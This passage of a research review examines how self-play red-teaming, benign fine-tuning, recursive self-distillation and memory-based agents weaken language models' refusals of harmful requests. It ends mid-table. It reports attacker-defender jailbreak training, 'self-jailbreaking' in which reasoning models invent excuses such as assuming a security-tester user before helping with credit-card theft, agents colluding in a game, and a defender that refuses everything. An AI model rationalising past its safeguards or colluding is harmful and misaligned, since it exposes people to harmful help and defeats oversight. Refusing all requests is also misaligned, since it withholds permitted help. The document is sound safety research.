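La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the equilibrium is a poor goal and that shared weights make the game less adversarial than it looks.

#### Refusing everything

If the attacker sends only requests for which no safe reply scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything can't improve its score. The attacker can't push that score below zero, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with all others, would also score zero against this attacker. Reaching equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether training has produced the ideal defender or one that refuses everything.

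This objection is sound against the theorem as an argument for useful models, but it applies less to Self-RedTeam in practice. Half of Self-RedTeam's seeds are harmless, and with equal weights, refusing a harmless request earns 0, while answering it earns 2. The trained models still answered most harmless requests.

Still, when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and the supervised fine-tuning, Llama refused too often. Only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded, but the model answered just 52.8% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Judged by attack success alone, this version would have looked like the best Llama defender in the comparison.

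#### Playing against oneself

The second objection is that when the attacker and defender share weights, the updates for both roles change the same parameters. After each exchange, the algorithm makes the successful role's output more likely and the other role's output less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model settles into "self-consistency", where the attacker avoids prompts that the defender already handles but doesn't find fundamentally stronger ones. This differs from the self-consistency trap in reasoning tasks, where a model learns to agree with its own wrong answers.

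Making failed attacks less likely isn't a fault in itself, since a separate attacker would learn to avoid them too. The particular problem with sharing is that an update meant for the defender also changes the attacker. If θ are the shared weights, θ⁺ the weights after a small defender update of size η, and *J*_A and *J*_D the two players' objectives, then

$$J_A(\theta^+) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla J_A(\theta), \nabla J_D(\theta)\rangle$$

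The angle-bracketed term is negative when the two players' updates point in opposing directions, so improving the defender then weakens the attacker.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this conflict in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 500 episodes, the average cosine similarity between the two updates was −0.008, where −1 means directly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The conflict was statistically clear, but for two updates of equal size it would cancel less than 1% of the progress each makes in a single step. Small conflicts could add up over a long run, but this figure alone isn't evidence that training would stall.

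La Malfa and colleagues have better evidence on the strength of the attackers, which suggests that sharing weights between the two roles makes attackers weaker. They froze the original model, trained a small set of added weights for each role, and then sent attacks based on 100 harmful requests to the original model. With 3 billion parameters, their attacker succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's. With 7 billion, the figures were 24% and 9%.

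### Separate weights as a reply

If weaker attackers make for weaker defenders, separating the roles should also improve the defence. La Malfa and colleagues found a clear improvement only in their smallest model. These are attack success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Before | Self-RedTeam | Separate added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | WildJailbreak | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
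| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 24.1 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 23.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | WildJailbreak | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 11.9 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

At 14B, Self-RedTeam had the better defender on both tests. The version with separate weights was also less stable, and some of its runs collapsed into nonsense. But at 3B it answered more of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. It also trains only about 1% to 3% as many weights. The size of the gains is uncertain because the two groups' results for Self-RedTeam differ greatly. La Malfa and colleagues report that WildJailbreak's attacks on the 14B model succeeded 66.1% of the time, and Liu and colleagues report 37.2%.

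In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues train the attacker and defender as two separate models, freezing each while the other learns. They first train the attacker on examples covering 20 ways of rewriting a request, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The alternating training then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts and, like Self-RedTeam, penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests. They report better defence than Self-RedTeam without a loss of helpfulness, but the attacker's extra training makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the separate weights.

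*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, an evaluator that learns to judge the defender's replies from labels chosen by majority vote among several other models. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. Unlike Self-RedTeam, TriPlay-RL therefore rewards the defender for doing better than a refusal, for example by pointing a distressed person towards support.

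After ten rounds, the attack success rate against Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, two sets of harmful requests. The model's scores on four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions all stayed within one point of their starting values. However, Tan and colleagues don't report a test of over-refusal. Their ablations also examine the attacker's training rather than the evaluator's, so it is unclear how much the evaluator contributes.

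#### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

An attacker with separate weights can still repeat itself. When Tan and colleagues trained an attacker without the other roles or a penalty for repetition, it succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. The full system's attacker succeeded 85.4% of the time against the weak model and 6.6% against Llama. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes larger-scale self-play between attacker and defender models, also found that training against several defenders made attacks more varied. It reports that training was stable and made the defender more robust on held-out tests.

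Defenders have a matching weakness, because training against current attacks can undo what they learned from earlier ones. *DACE* (2026), which builds on MAGIC, measures this loss as the average rise in old attacks' success rate against the latest defender. If a set of attacks succeeded 10% of the time at step 100 and 25% at step 300, the rise is 15 percentage points. *DACE* returns old attacks to the training data and rewards the attacker for using different strategies.

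*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safety Self-Play, which also revisits past failures but uses one model for both roles. An outside judge scores each reply from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and the attacker's reward rises with the score while the defender's falls. Replay trains the defender again on attacks that once beat it, even if the current attacker has stopped using them, but it can't help with attacks that the attacker never found.

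## Whether self-made tasks cause the loss, or any further training does

Self-play on Python puzzles often makes a model refuse less, but so does training in which people supply every problem. If ordinary training explains the whole loss, the precautions needed for any fine-tuning are enough, but if self-made tasks do extra damage, developers would also have to change what the proposer writes. The loss has four candidate causes: further training of any kind, learning to reason at length, the lack of a reward for refusing, and something specific to tasks that the model writes itself. Several could operate at once.

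### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Later researchers argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model usually continues the way it starts, for example by refusing after "I can't help" or listing steps after "Step 1". A small change in how replies begin could therefore undo much of the safety training.

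Newer experiments show that the loss depends heavily on the kind of training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five datasets. Three (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) pair general instructions with helpful answers, and the other two contain school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for 200 steps. The researchers measured the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, leaving out refusals, lectures and gibberish, and counted a rise of at least 10 percentage points as weakened refusal.

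Across the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, training on Dolly in 18 and training on Code-Alpaca in 15. Training on GSM8K weakened it in only three, all on one model, and training on MedQA in none. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on Alpaca, it began its answer with planning the heist, but after training on GSM8K it still refused.

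Absolute Zero's puzzles resemble GSM8K more than Alpaca, because they are narrow problems with checkable answers. If this pattern carried over to self-play, the puzzles would do little harm, but studies disagree about how much GSM8K training harms safety. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K or MedQA, it fulfilled at most 1.4% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced the same model's safety. The two groups' training settings or tests must account for the difference.

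Among the 138 models, full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did more damage than LoRA. On the three instruction datasets, Llama fulfilled 54% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after LoRA. Absolute Zero also updates all the weights. Results varied with the random seed as well. Three runs with the same model and data but different seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. Most safety results for self-play come from a single run per model, so a loss of 5 points in one of them could easily be due to the seed.

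#### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might refuse less because it no longer recognises harmful requests, or because recognising them no longer leads it to refuse. Cao and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They fitted each probe to the original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

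The models still encoded whether a request was harmful. At the last token of the request, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that fulfilled 92% of the harmful requests. The separation between the two shrank a few tokens later, just before the reply begins. There, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others.

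Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that training on 100 harmless examples could raise the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Refusal collapsed about equally whether they chose examples whose updates conflict strongly with safety training, examples whose updates conflict little, or examples at random. This counts against the view of some earlier researchers, who had blamed a few unusual examples with high conflict.

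They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, they computed

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where *x*_i is a harmful request and *y*_i a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is high if a small step in the worst direction would greatly change the probability of refusing. After training on the 100 examples, it rose 11.2 times in part of the last layer. The same measure for correct answers to science questions rose only 1.2 times.

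This sensitivity is only a partial explanation. The original safety training had made refusals roughly 100 times less sensitive through most of the network, so one would expect the first few updates to do little harm. In a more convincing second experiment, Guo and colleagues copied internal activations between the safe model and the fine-tuned one, and found that the late layers control the switch between refusing and complying. Adding a fixed refusal-style prefix also cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights, as one would expect if the opening of a reply strongly influences whether the model refuses.

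Both groups trained their models to imitate answers from existing datasets, which generally disturbs a model's earlier behaviour more than reinforcement learning on its own answers does. So these experiments show how easily refusal can break, but not that self-play breaks it in the same way.

### Reasoning towards an excuse

Models usually solve harder problems by writing out more reasoning first, and in that reasoning they can argue themselves out of a refusal. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed, with no evidence in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. Other models decided that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story.

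The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included s1.1, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's Nemotron. Attack success rates on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test rose from below 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it. Self-jailbreaking, meaning an excuse of this kind in the reasoning before a harmful answer, accounted for 20% to 60% of the successes. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels agreed well with human labels on 250 examples.

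These models also still recognised harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they acknowledged in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. At least one of them, s1.1, had not copied its excuses from its training data, since none of its 1,000 training examples contained the common phrases, such as "maybe the user".

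#### Testing whether the excuse matters

An excuse could be just a by-product of a decision to comply. To test this, Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the activations of s1.1-7B's starting model, one that tracks willingness to comply and one that tracks how harmful the request seems. In 102 cases, they measured both patterns in s1.1-7B before and after the sentence containing the excuse. For comparison, they regenerated that sentence from the same point until it contained no excuse.

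| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With an excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated, without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" just after the excuse made the model refuse more often. The excuses therefore do contribute to compliance.

These excuses are only part of the cause, however. At the end of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its activations were already much further towards compliance than those of its starting model. Cao and colleagues found the change in their fine-tuned models close to the same point. In addition, at least 40% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained no excuse.

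It is uncertain how much of this applies to reinforcement learning. The detailed analysis covers only s1.1-7B, which learned by imitating worked solutions. Yong and Bach list UniReason and Nemotron as trained by reinforcement learning alone and report self-jailbreaking in both. Cho and colleagues, however, measured only small changes after RLVR. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Yong and Bach use a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so even mildly harmful answers can count as successes.

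Absolute Zero teaches a model to reason before answering, so it could produce the same excuses. One could test this by giving a trained model the same harmful requests with reasoning on and off. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer. If turning off reasoning also restored an Absolute Zero model's refusals, the reasoning would be the likely cause of the loss.

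### No reward for refusing

If nothing in the training rewards refusal, one might expect it to decay for lack of upkeep. The argument has four premises:

1. *The training tasks contain no harmful requests.* *Your Agent May Misevolve* supports this for one model, the 7B coding model, whose self-made problems were ordinary coding tasks.
2. *Neither reward depends on refusing such requests.* This is true by design in Absolute Zero, and false of the attacker and defender games.
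3. *Training on the tasks changes weights that refusal depends on.* Chae and colleagues found that more than half the weights in the 7B coding model changed, but not whether those weights affect refusal.
4. *Without upkeep, such changes weaken refusal.* This premise carries most of the argument, and existing experiments contradict it as a general rule.

The same 138 fine-tuned models provide evidence against the fourth premise. Their training data contained nothing designed to preserve refusal, and their internal activations shifted even when refusal survived. Yet 54 of them stayed within 10 percentage points of their original rate of harmful compliance. The largest, Qwen3-32B, fulfilled 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 1.0% or less after each of its six runs on mathematics and medical questions.

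#### An attempt at a proof

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, offer a formal version of the argument. They claim that no system can keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain as safe as it began. They represent human standards by an ideal distribution of text, π\*, and the model's weights after round *t* by Θ_t. If each round uses only data from the model itself, then the information that the weights carry about π\* can't grow:

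$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

This is a standard result, but it allows the information to stay the same, as it would in a system that never changed its weights.

To get an actual decline, the proof turns to sampling. If a type of text *A* has probability *P*(*A*), the chance that it is missing from *N* samples is

$$(1-P(A))^N \le e^{-N P(A)}$$

If one in 100,000 of a model's self-play outputs is a refusal and each round uses 10,000 outputs, about 90% of rounds will contain no refusals. The proof *assumes* that when neither *A* nor anything similar appears in a round, the expected probability of *A* shrinks by some fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. If that fraction were 5%, 36% of the original probability would remain after 20 such rounds. This assumption is the same as the fourth premise, so the proof can't support that premise.

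The probabilities also refer to text in general rather than replies to particular requests. A model may almost never refuse a Python puzzle and still refuse 99% of requests for a bomb recipe, so the rarity of refusals in self-play is little evidence of how often the model refuses harmful requests. And the measure of safety is the distance from π\*, so a model that started answering every harmful request with the same refusal could count as less safe.

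*The Devil Behind Moltbook* also reports a decline in safety in two small experiments, one a proposer-solver loop modelled on Dr. Zero. The result fits the argument, but it would fit any of the other causes just as well. The lack of a reward explains why self-play doesn't repair a loss of refusal, but something else has to start the loss.

### What self-made tasks might add

Self-play differs from ordinary RLVR in ways that could plausibly do extra harm. The proposer keeps changing the tasks, so the solver never trains on a fixed set. The proposer is also rewarded for making problems difficult, and its prompt is about testing someone's intelligence, which might encourage an adversarial manner. Both roles share one set of weights, so each step trains the model on proposals as well as answers.

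Some evidence suggests that the extra training matters. Chae and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's token choices fell as Absolute Zero training went on. In the 3B model, entropy stayed higher when they stopped updating the proposer. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the weights and so speeds up the fall in entropy. If so, 200 steps of self-play may change a model more than 200 steps of training as a solver alone. They did not test refusal.

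In Liu, Fu and Ho's results, however, refusal fell about as far with EVOL-RL, which has no proposer, as with Absolute Zero. A model can evidently lose much of its refusal without writing its own tasks. But self-training in general could still be the cause, because EVOL-RL rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote. EVOL-RL also uses a different algorithm from Absolute Zero, so the similar falls could have different causes.

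#### Two models from the same starting point

Published results also allow a comparison between self-play and RLVR on human-written problems. One of the Absolute Zero models and a model called SimpleRL-Zoo, which another group trained on mathematics problems, both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Shao and colleagues tested the first and Cho and colleagues tested the second, and the results are much closer than the two papers' conclusions. The table gives the share of harmful replies, in per cent:

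| Trained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | HarmBench | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| Absolute Zero | HEx-PHI | 41.0 | 43.7 |
| Absolute Zero | SALAD-Bench | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | BeaverTails | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Hate speech | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Physical safety | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Other harmful questions | 29.0 | 33.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Divisive topics | 15.0 | 15.0 |

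Neither model improved on any of these tests. Absolute Zero rose 4.5 points on HarmBench (standard error about 3.4), and SimpleRL-Zoo rose 2.6 points over all its prompts (standard error about 1.7). The difference between these rises could easily be due to chance. Absolute Zero's rise on SALAD-Bench is larger and much more certain, but SimpleRL-Zoo was not tested on that benchmark.

The two groups also ran their tests very differently:

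| | Absolute Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Self-made Python puzzles | Human-written mathematics problems |
| Algorithm | TRR++ | GRPO |
| Harmful requests | About 22,000 from three sets | 1,418 from five other sets |
| Judges | HarmBench's classifier, MD-Judge and GPT-4.1, one for each set | HarmBench's classifier and a 0–4 harm score, both on every set |
| Prompt | Qwen's chat format, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant | A bare format ending "Let's think step by step" |
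| Choice of tokens | Always the most probable | Random sampling at temperature 0.6 |

These differences have a larger effect than the training. With HarmBench's classifier as judge, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 36.0% of requests in one study and 26.0% in the other. That 10-point gap, for identical weights, is larger than nearly every change in the table above. The choice of judge matters even within one study. On the hate speech prompts, SimpleRL-Zoo was slightly more harmful than its base model according to HarmBench's classifier, but the other judge's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.89 out of 4.

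### The missing control

Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the source of the tasks. Researchers would start from one instruction-tuned model that reliably refuses harmful requests. They would train some copies with full self-play and others on human-written Python problems of the same three kinds, using the same algorithm, number of updates and answer format. A Python interpreter would mark every answer in both groups.

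A third group would separate the tasks from the act of writing them. These copies would train only as solvers, on the exact tasks that the self-play runs had produced, in the same order. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Cause of the loss | Human-written tasks | Self-made tasks, solver only | Full self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training on such problems | Refusal falls | Falls about as much | Falls about as much |
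| The content or order of self-made tasks | Little change | Refusal falls | Refusal falls |
| Training as proposer | Little change | Little change | Refusal falls |

Each group would need several random seeds, since Cao and colleagues found that results typically differed by 5 points between seeds. The groups should also receive the same total number of updates, including those for proposals. Otherwise full self-play could look worse only because it trains the model more. Testing every copy with and without reasoning would show how much of any loss comes from self-jailbreaking.

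In the closest published comparison, Chae and colleagues counted how many weights each training method changed, and Absolute Zero fell between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning. This would suggest that Absolute Zero causes an intermediate loss of refusal if the number of changed weights determined the loss, but nobody has shown that relationship.

### Agents whose weights never change

An agent can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests without any training. Some agents improve by keeping notes on past tasks and adding the relevant ones to their prompts. One is SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to the computer-use system SEAgent. Shao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. On RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from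 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent refused 72 fewer requests but only 32 more attacks succeeded, so more than half of the lost refusals became replies that did not count as successful attacks.

Shao and colleagues saw a similar fall when a program called AFlow redesigned an agent's workflow to improve its coding. The agent had originally written one answer to each request, but in the new workflow it wrote three, and a selection step combined them into one. The refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to favour detailed answers, and a refusal contains little detail. If the three attempts were independent and the system refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. Selection alone could therefore explain nearly all of the fall, even if the model was just as likely to refuse on each attempt as before.

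The most careful study of memory is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models memories from harmless tasks only, and attack success rose for every model on tests of both web browsing and household robots. Longer prompts can themselves make a model behave worse, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, a test of web agents, in per cent:

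| Model | No memories | Memories | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories caused most of the rise. The researchers read through the failures and found that most came from memories of how to carry out a task, such as opening a container and placing something inside. These memories contained many examples of acting but none of declining. On the household test, however, 18% to 39% of the new failures, depending on the model, occurred because the memories had corrected the agent's formatting. In those cases, the agent had become better at completing harmful tasks, but not necessarily more willing to attempt them.

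*SEABench* tests whether an agent's own updates cause failures by running each agent alongside a copy that can't update itself. Across 48 sequences of tasks, it found updated agents that disclosed private information or skipped a required confirmation when their copies did not. The benchmark searches for such cases and revises its tasks to bring them out, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

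Fine-tuning on helpful answers and filling a prompt with completed tasks may weaken refusals in a similar way, since both give the model many examples of doing what someone asked. A KL penalty or a limit on weight changes can't prevent the loss caused by the prompt. An agent that trains by self-play and keeps a memory could lose refusals in both ways, and a safety test of the model without its memory would detect only the loss from training.

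## Whether the loss grows with each round of training

Self-play repeats the same cycle many times, so a small loss of refusal in each cycle could add up to a large one. The loss could also happen early on and then stop. Testing only before training and after a few hundred steps can't distinguish these cases.

Repetition can mean three things. A single run can last longer, as when Absolute Zero trains for 500 steps instead of 200. A system can go through more rounds, as when R-Zero alternates between training the proposer and training the solver. Or each finished model can be used to train the next one. A result for one kind of repetition may not hold for the others.

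### Steady losses and one-time losses

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests before self-play. If each round removes 5% of the remaining refusals, the refusal rate after *n* rounds is 98% × 0.95ⁿ. Or the first round might cut the rate to 72% and later rounds might leave it there.

| Rounds | Steady loss (%) | One-time loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 98 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 72 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 72 |
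| 6 | 72.0 | 72 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 72 |
| 20 | 35.1 | 72 |

After three rounds, the model with the steady loss looks much safer than the other. After six rounds the two are indistinguishable, and by round 20 the model with the steady loss refuses only about half as often as the other.

### Longer runs

The best evidence on longer runs comes from *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, by Liu and colleagues. Gemma-2-2B-IT refused 98.65% of harmful requests before training and 75.38% after 500 steps of EVOL-RL. In a separate test of 5,000 steps, the same starting model ended up refusing 61.24%.

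If the two results are comparable, the loss continued but slowed sharply. The refusal rate fell by 23.3 percentage points in the first 500 steps and by 14.1 in the next 4,500. If every 500 steps had removed the same fraction of refusals as the first 500, the model would have refused less than 7% of requests by the end. But the decline continued past the 70% to 75% at which Liu and colleagues say their shorter runs stabilised.

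The comparison is uncertain because the appendix doesn't name the algorithm used for the 5,000-step run. If that run used Absolute Zero, some of the extra loss might come from the change of method. The appendix also gives only the final score, so refusal could have settled at 61% by step 1,000 or still have been falling at step 5,000. Liu and colleagues note that runs of this kind usually converge or stop at around 500 steps, so this one is a stress test rather than typical practice.

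### More rounds of proposer and solver

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds of proposer-solver training modelled on Dr. Zero. They started from Qwen3-8B and updated its weights in every round. After each round they attacked the models on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, using GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to it.

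Attack success rose over the 20 rounds, with some large fluctuations. The average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the most direct evidence that safety keeps getting worse as proposer-solver rounds accumulate. In the original Dr. Zero experiments, accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds, so for most of the 20 rounds the solver may have been losing safety while gaining little ability.

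The attack already worked well before any self-play, with a starting score of 3.6. The experiment therefore measures how a weak defence against an optimised attack got weaker, which may differ from how often a model refuses plain requests. Fifty requests are too few to show the shape of the decline. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of each measurement is about 7 percentage points, so a difference between neighbouring rounds is weak evidence of a real change. The experiment also had no comparison group trained for 20 rounds on human-written questions.

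### A teacher that changes with its student

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied the effects of repeating self-distillation many times in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. The teacher sees a request plus some extra text, and the student learns to behave as though it had seen the extra text too.

The extra text in the main experiments was a short, harmless cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The training requests were 20 harmful questions, and the original models answered all of them with a refusal or a safe reply. One version of the method, called off-policy, works like this:

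1. The model receives a harmful request with the cue and writes an answer.
2. The student, which is the same model without the cue, learns to assign the teacher's probabilities to each token of that answer.
3. The updated model becomes both teacher and student for the next request.

The loss for a request *x* with cue *f* is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

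where *y* is the teacher's answer and θ̄ is a copy of the current weights that stays fixed during the update. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher then assesses each token with the cue in view.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that didn't include the training questions. With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training raised the share of requests the models complied with from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. Scores on school mathematics and following instructions didn't fall, so tests of general ability wouldn't have revealed the change.

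The variations on the experiment show what the effect depends on. These are off-policy results for Qwen3 14B:

| Version of the experiment | Compliance on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31% |
| "Excellent", 20 harmful requests | 97% |
| "Excellent", 5 harmful and 15 harmless requests | 72% |
| "Excellent", harmless requests chosen to cause damage | 83% |
| "Excellent", harmless requests chosen at random | No rise |
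| Friendly comments from a simulated user, harmful requests | Up to 64% |
| "Do not help with my request", harmful requests | No rise |
| "Excellent", with the original model as a permanent teacher | No rise |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the first teacher's safe answers | Slight fall |

The most informative control used the same cue and requests with a permanent teacher, and the model didn't become less safe. The loss therefore depends on the teacher changing with its student. When the teacher changes this way, each round's small shift can add to the earlier ones, whereas a permanent teacher keeps the student close to the same fixed point.

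#### How many generations there were

The paper calls the process recursive because each self-distilled model teaches the next. But each generation lasts only one weight update on one answer, so the experiment is closer to one long training run whose target keeps changing than to a series of fully trained models. The off-policy results with "Excellent" come from 120 updates for Qwen3 and 80 for Phi-4. The corresponding on-policy results took 1,000 and 600 updates, and compliance reached only 47% to 57%.

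From each run, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the most harmful behaviour on a separate set of questions, after excluding checkpoints that produced nonsense in more than 5% of replies. The rates are therefore close to the worst point in each run. With more training, the models eventually broke down and produced nonsense.

High compliance doesn't always mean dangerous advice. Harmless requests chosen to raise Qwen3's compliance brought it to 83%, but the model's score on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful replies are, reached only 24%. When asked for a guide to killing a polar bear, one Qwen3 model complied by recommending a broadsword and a longbow.

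#### Why a harmless cue might do this

The proposed explanation is that the cue slightly changes how the model begins its answer, and repetition amplifies the change. In Qwen3, the growing difference from the original model was mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, where safety training is thought to have most of its effect. "Do not help with my request" pushes those tokens towards a refusal, so repeating it does no harm. The effect also grew with model size. Compliance rose by 64 points in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but fell slightly in a 0.6-billion-parameter one, perhaps because larger models respond more strongly to a cue.

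This can't be the whole explanation, because before training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a request didn't make the models comply more often, and sometimes made them comply less. Amplifying that initial effect should have left them at least as safe as before, so something else must push them towards compliance later. Once harmful answers begin to appear, a cue that praises every answer will praise those too, but this wouldn't explain why a remark about owls has a similar effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe their account as an initial hypothesis.

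The result shows that a model can lose nearly all its refusals through repeated training on its own output, with no harmful answers at the start, but not that self-play on Python puzzles has the same effect. Random harmless requests caused no loss, and finding ones that did required a search that used an already misaligned model. Absolute Zero also takes its answers from Python, which doesn't change as the model does.

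R-Zero and EVOL-RL are closer to the moving teacher because their labels come from the current model's majority vote. If changing labels were the main cause of the loss, R-Zero and EVOL-RL should lose more refusals than Absolute Zero. But Liu and colleagues found that refusals fell by similar amounts with EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero over 500 steps, so another cause probably contributes there as well.

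### Whether small losses reach a tipping point

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* for a possibility other than a steady or one-time loss: an agent's behaviour can pass a threshold, after which bad conduct sustains itself. They tested agents whose weights stay fixed while only the record of past choices and rewards in the prompt grows from round to round. The experiments measured tool use, collusion and bargaining, but not refusal.

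The idea of a threshold comes from game theory, which has theorems about choices that become more rewarding as more people make them. Such a choice dies out if fewer than a critical number of people adopt it, and spreads to everyone if more do. Han and colleagues built this rule into a game for eight agents, who gained from colluding only if enough of them joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion increased over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, collusion usually fell, often to almost nothing. The results show that repetition can make agents behave better when misconduct fails, but not that language models have a threshold of their own, because the threshold here is a rule of the game.

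The tool-use experiment has no built-in threshold. Models solved easy mathematics problems, for which running Python code was an unnecessary expense, and then faced 157 hard problems on which it helped. This is how often two models used the tool on the hard problems, in per cent:

| Rounds | Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 41.4 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 45.2 |
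| 3 | 26.8 | 45.9 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 47.1 |

Qwen3's rate fell by roughly the same proportion each round. If it had lost exactly 21% of its remaining rate each time, the sequence would have been 45, 35, 28, 22 and 17, which is close to the measured rates. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell early and then levelled off, so neither decline looks like a tipping point. Han and colleagues write that the Qwen3 models' sharpest drop came between the second and third rounds, but in their own figures it came earlier for all three versions they tested.

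A bargaining experiment gives the idea more support. Agents had to argue for higher or lower values in a negotiation. Those based on GPT models mostly kept to their assigned side until around the third round, when violations began to rise faster. A Qwen3 model trained to keep to its role rarely broke it in any of the six rounds.

Even a sudden fall wouldn't prove that there is a threshold. Suppose each round reduces the log-odds of refusing, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by the same amount, 0.5. From a starting rate of 98%, refusal would go like this:

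| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
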